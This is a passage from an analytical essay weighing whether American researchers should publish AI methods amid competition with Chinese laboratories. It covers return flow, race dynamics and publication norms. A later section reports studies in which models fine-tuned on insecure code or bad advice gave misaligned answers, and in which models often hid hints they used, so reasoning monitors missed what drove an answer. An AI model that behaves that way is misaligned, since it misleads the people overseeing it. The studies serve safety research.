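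If both sides share everything, the balance shifts toward the side with the worse methods. Suppose American laboratories have ten times as many chips as Chinese ones and get four times as much useful computation from each. Their advantage is 40 to 1, and sharing would reduce it to 10 to 1, the ratio of chips. If Chinese methods were instead twice as efficient, the American advantage would start at 5 to 1, and sharing would raise it to 10 to 1.

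Liang's estimates suggest that China's position has changed. In 2024 he thought that China's best developers needed twice as much computation because of weaker model designs and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026) reports that by May 2026 he called resources the only gap with the United States. The circulated transcript puts DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips or their equivalent, roughly a tenth of what leading American laboratories have. Liang was raising money to buy more chips, so he had a reason to blame the gap on them. But if his methods are as good as American ones, he has less to learn from American papers, and a full exchange disadvantages the United States less than it would have in 2024.

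Chinese groups can probably keep producing useful methods with fewer chips. Barnett concludes from his catalogue of pretraining techniques that American restrictions on chip exports are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. If recent trends continue, a typical new technique in 2028 would require the equivalent of about 1,000 Nvidia H100s, well within DeepSeek's reported supply. Barnett also suggests that scarcity may push researchers towards techniques that suit systems with less computing power. In that case, Chinese groups would publish more papers on problems that American laboratories have less need to solve.

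### How long the return takes

Research that comes back from Chinese laboratories protects the American lead only if it arrives before the lead matters. DeepSeek published its version of Meta's multi-token prediction eight months after Meta published the method, and Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in a large model about nine months after that method was published. Google's GShard had been public for three and a half years when DeepSeek introduced its smaller experts. Moonshot moved much faster with Muon, which Jordan developed in 2024, and published its fixes in February 2025. Microsoft's researchers were building on those fixes two months later.

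American developers then have to test the Chinese improvement and use it in their own models, which may take months more. The American lead is roughly three to eight months, so a slow exchange can take longer than the lead itself. These examples also leave out the American papers that nobody in China improved, so the average return is probably smaller and later than they suggest.

Suppose the return has an even chance of arriving before developers reach the dangerous capability. The expected return flow in the original example is then half a month, and the expected loss of lead is 1.5 months instead of 1. For the exchange to break even, the Chinese follow-on papers would have to be worth four months when they arrived in time.

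The exchange may be getting faster. According to The Low Down, Liang told investors that AI is already very useful in building DeepSeek's next models, although it works only alongside people. AI that tests published ideas quickly would make follow-on papers appear sooner, but also dangerous capabilities, so it is hard to say whether gains in return would be more likely to arrive in time.

### Bostrom's warning about a close race

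In 2017, when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all regularly presented their latest research, Bostrom expected openness about algorithms and code to make the race towards advanced AI closer, because developers would then differ mainly in computing power and data. In a closer race, a laboratory might have to give up its lead if it needed six months to finish and test a safety mechanism. It would face the same problem if a safe system ran much more slowly than an unsafe one.

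Having many close competitors adds to the danger, because one of them may go ahead without safeguards. Suppose each competitor has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. With five competitors, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent, and with twenty it is 88 per cent. Bostrom does not give these figures, but they illustrate his argument.

Return flow does little to ease competition among American laboratories. A Chinese follow-on paper may restore a month of the American lead over China, but it is available to every American laboratory and to developers elsewhere. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all gain a month from it, none of them gains on the other two. A smaller company may even catch up enough to become a serious competitor. The formula for lost lead leaves out these effects because it treats each country as one developer.

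Bostrom considered the effect on competition more important than the effect on speed because a little more openness would change the speed of AI development only modestly. He was comparing the likely sizes of the two effects, which the formula already includes in *a*, *b* and *r*. His argument therefore doesn't establish that λ is above 1, meaning that a month of lead is worth more than a month of extra time for everyone.

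He also saw benefits in a closer race, which makes one small group less likely to keep the gains from advanced AI for itself. Responding to an early version of the paper in *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of such concentration. She asked which parts of AI research should be open and which closed, instead of treating openness as a single choice. Bostrom's conclusions also depend on what is shared. He thought openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else, but he was much less sure about algorithms and code.

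The case for openness about algorithms was stronger when Bostrom made it. He noted that if advanced AI was still far off, work published early would have spread by the time it mattered, so early openness might bring benefits without making the final race closer. By the end of 2026, developers such as Amodei were warning of dangerous swarms of agents within a year. Publication can't be undone, and a training method published now may still be new when those systems arrive.

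Bostrom thought that a commitment to share could make the race less hostile. Developers who expect to benefit even if they lose have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. This is probably the best argument for mutual openness, because it could make everyone more careful as well as faster. But the commitment has to be hard to reverse, and American laboratories have already reversed much of their openness. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek would not change to closed source. In 2026, 刘 reports, he told investors only that its strongest models would probably stay open.

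### A rule for one paper or for the field

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse it or to help people prevent misuse. The debate had begun in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 language model for fear of fake news and other abuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. Other researchers compared the model to a software flaw, which people can repair more quickly once they know about it.

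Shevlane and Dafoe doubted the comparison with software flaws. A company can often fix a software flaw in weeks and send the fix to every user. Protecting people from an imitation of their boss's voice is much harder, because recognising voices is an ordinary part of working life. They tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They did not weigh this against the wider benefits of science. They also suggested that the same questions could apply to careless users as well as malicious ones.

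Under their framework, the groups that gain most from a paper are capable enough to use its method but not to discover it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". DeepSeek may fall outside this zone for a modest change to a router, which its researchers could find themselves, but inside it for a training recipe that took an American laboratory hundreds of expensive experiments. Releasing code extends the benefit to less skilled groups, and releasing weights extends it to groups that can't afford to train a model. A researcher who thinks only about DeepSeek could therefore overlook a less capable and less careful developer that gains more.

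Shevlane and Dafoe also challenge the usual way of estimating counterfactual uplift. They think authors should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", and set aside the argument that withholding a paper is pointless because another group will soon publish the same idea. Otherwise several groups could each publish a harmful method because each expected another to do so.

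The choice can reverse a judgement about the American lead. The monitoring paper discussed earlier lengthened that lead by a month, but only because another group was about to publish nearly the same technique. Ignoring that group raises the estimated Chinese gain from one month to three, so the paper would be judged to shorten the lead by a month.

Anyone who applies this rule has to apply it to the return flow too. If the whole field withheld a type of method, the Chinese follow-on papers would stop as well, so all of their value belongs in *r*. Counting the full Chinese gain from a field's publications but only the small return from one paper would be inconsistent.

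A researcher who withholds a method usually can't get the whole field to do the same, especially when part of the field is in Beijing. If another group publishes the method next month, withholding it has gained very little. An alternative is to compare a release with what is already available, as Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues did for open models in 2024. Lambert summarises their finding as a very small increase in the documented risks of text models. That result is more than two years old and concerns released models, so it is weak evidence about publishing a training method in late 2026.

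The rule for the whole field seems better suited to a laboratory's publication policy or a conference's guidelines, because such policies and guidelines affect many papers and others may copy them. An author with a single finished paper and good evidence of a competing paper has a stronger case for counting only the time the finished paper saves.

### Outside checks and safety research

Measuring gains in months of progress leaves out what both sides learn about whether published results are true. For example, researchers in Singapore found faults in GRPO's formula, and Moonshot found that Muon's advantage shrank in longer runs. American developers could use both findings, although better training also increases *r*.

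Chinese model weights have also helped American researchers check results. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues at the University of Washington trained an Alibaba Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is correct. Its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 with rewards for correct answers. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and Olmo models. Researchers who tested a new reward only on Qwen might therefore have credited their method with gains that were peculiar to the model.

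Researchers in Western countries also use Chinese models to study AI safety. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of their selected questions. They found a weaker effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI's model or its training service.

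Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues used Qwen models of several sizes to make this behaviour easier to study. They replaced the insecure code with texts such as bad medical advice. Their misaligned models gave coherent answers 99 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent in the earlier work, and the effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. A university group can run a model of that size on one ordinary graphics card and examine what changes inside it.

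DeepSeek's R1 was useful because it showed its full reasoning. Anthropic's Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked for cases where a model used the hint to choose its answer. R1 mentioned the hint in 39 per cent of those cases, and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25 per cent. This suggests that monitoring a model's reasoning can miss what influenced its answer. Anthropic could not have run the same test on OpenAI's o1, which hid its reasoning from users.

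It is less certain how much these studies depended on Chinese models. Turner and colleagues found the same behaviour in Llama and Gemma, which are American models, so they could have done much of the work without Qwen. R1 was harder to replace in early 2025. An American author deciding whether to publish also can't count much of this research as a benefit of publishing, because DeepSeek and Alibaba would probably have released their weights without that author's paper.

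Bostrom gave a reason to think outsiders' work helps safety more than capabilities. Developers can easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe, but they soon learn from benchmarks and customers whether it is capable. Outsiders may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, than a company that profits mainly from capability does. This supports giving outsiders access to models and safety methods more than it supports publishing a faster way to train.

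Chinese developers may not use that access for safety. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of advanced AI never came up in Liang's meeting with investors, even though he seemed to assume that such systems would be open. That omission is weak evidence about what DeepSeek's engineers do, but it gives an American author little reason to expect safety research in return.

### Safety papers, efficiency methods and training methods

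The table gives illustrative values for three kinds of paper, again counting Chinese laboratories' lack of caution double. Where a cell has two numbers, the second includes the return flow.

| | Safety paper | Efficiency method | General training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| American gain, *a* | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese gain, *b* | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Return flow, *r* | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Total speed | 1, then 1.25 | 2.5, then 3.5 | 5, then 6 |
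| Lost lead | 0, then −0.25 | 0.5, then −0.5 | 3, then 2 |
| Speed weighted by incaution | 1.5, then 1.75 | 4, then 5 | 9, then 10 |

For a safety paper, such as one on monitoring a model's reasoning, the return flow hardly matters. The judgement depends on whether the safety benefit exceeds the harm from a small gain in speed. Anyone who counts Chinese carelessness double should also count safety improvements at Chinese laboratories double. If the method gives each country the equivalent of *m* months of safety work, the benefit is *m* + 2*m* = 3*m*, which exceeds the harm of 1.75 once *m* is above about 0.6. The author can improve the balance by leaving out training details that readers don't need in order to use or check the monitor.

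Gains in return are most likely to change the judgement when a paper describes an efficiency method. Chinese groups are good at this work, publish much of it, and could often find a similar method without help. With the numbers in the table, return flow turns a loss of half a month's lead into a gain of half a month. An author who cares mainly about the lead could then publish in good conscience, while one who wants AI to slow down would object more than before. Delay weakens the case for publishing, because if the return flow has an even chance of arriving in time, the expected change in the lead is zero.

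Publishing a general training method is more likely to be harmful on all three accounts. The laboratory that invented the method already uses it, so only other American companies gain, while a capable Chinese follower may skip a long series of failed experiments. In the example, Chinese groups would have to give back three months to cancel the lost lead. Most follow-on papers refine a method and add less value than the original did, and the inventor may have already made the same refinements privately.

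Some papers belong to more than one kind. In 2017, researchers developed a way to train models from human judgements for safety purposes, but it was also a general training method. An author in that position should estimate the Chinese gain from the training method, not from the safety application, and should not expect Chinese follow-on papers to offset that gain.
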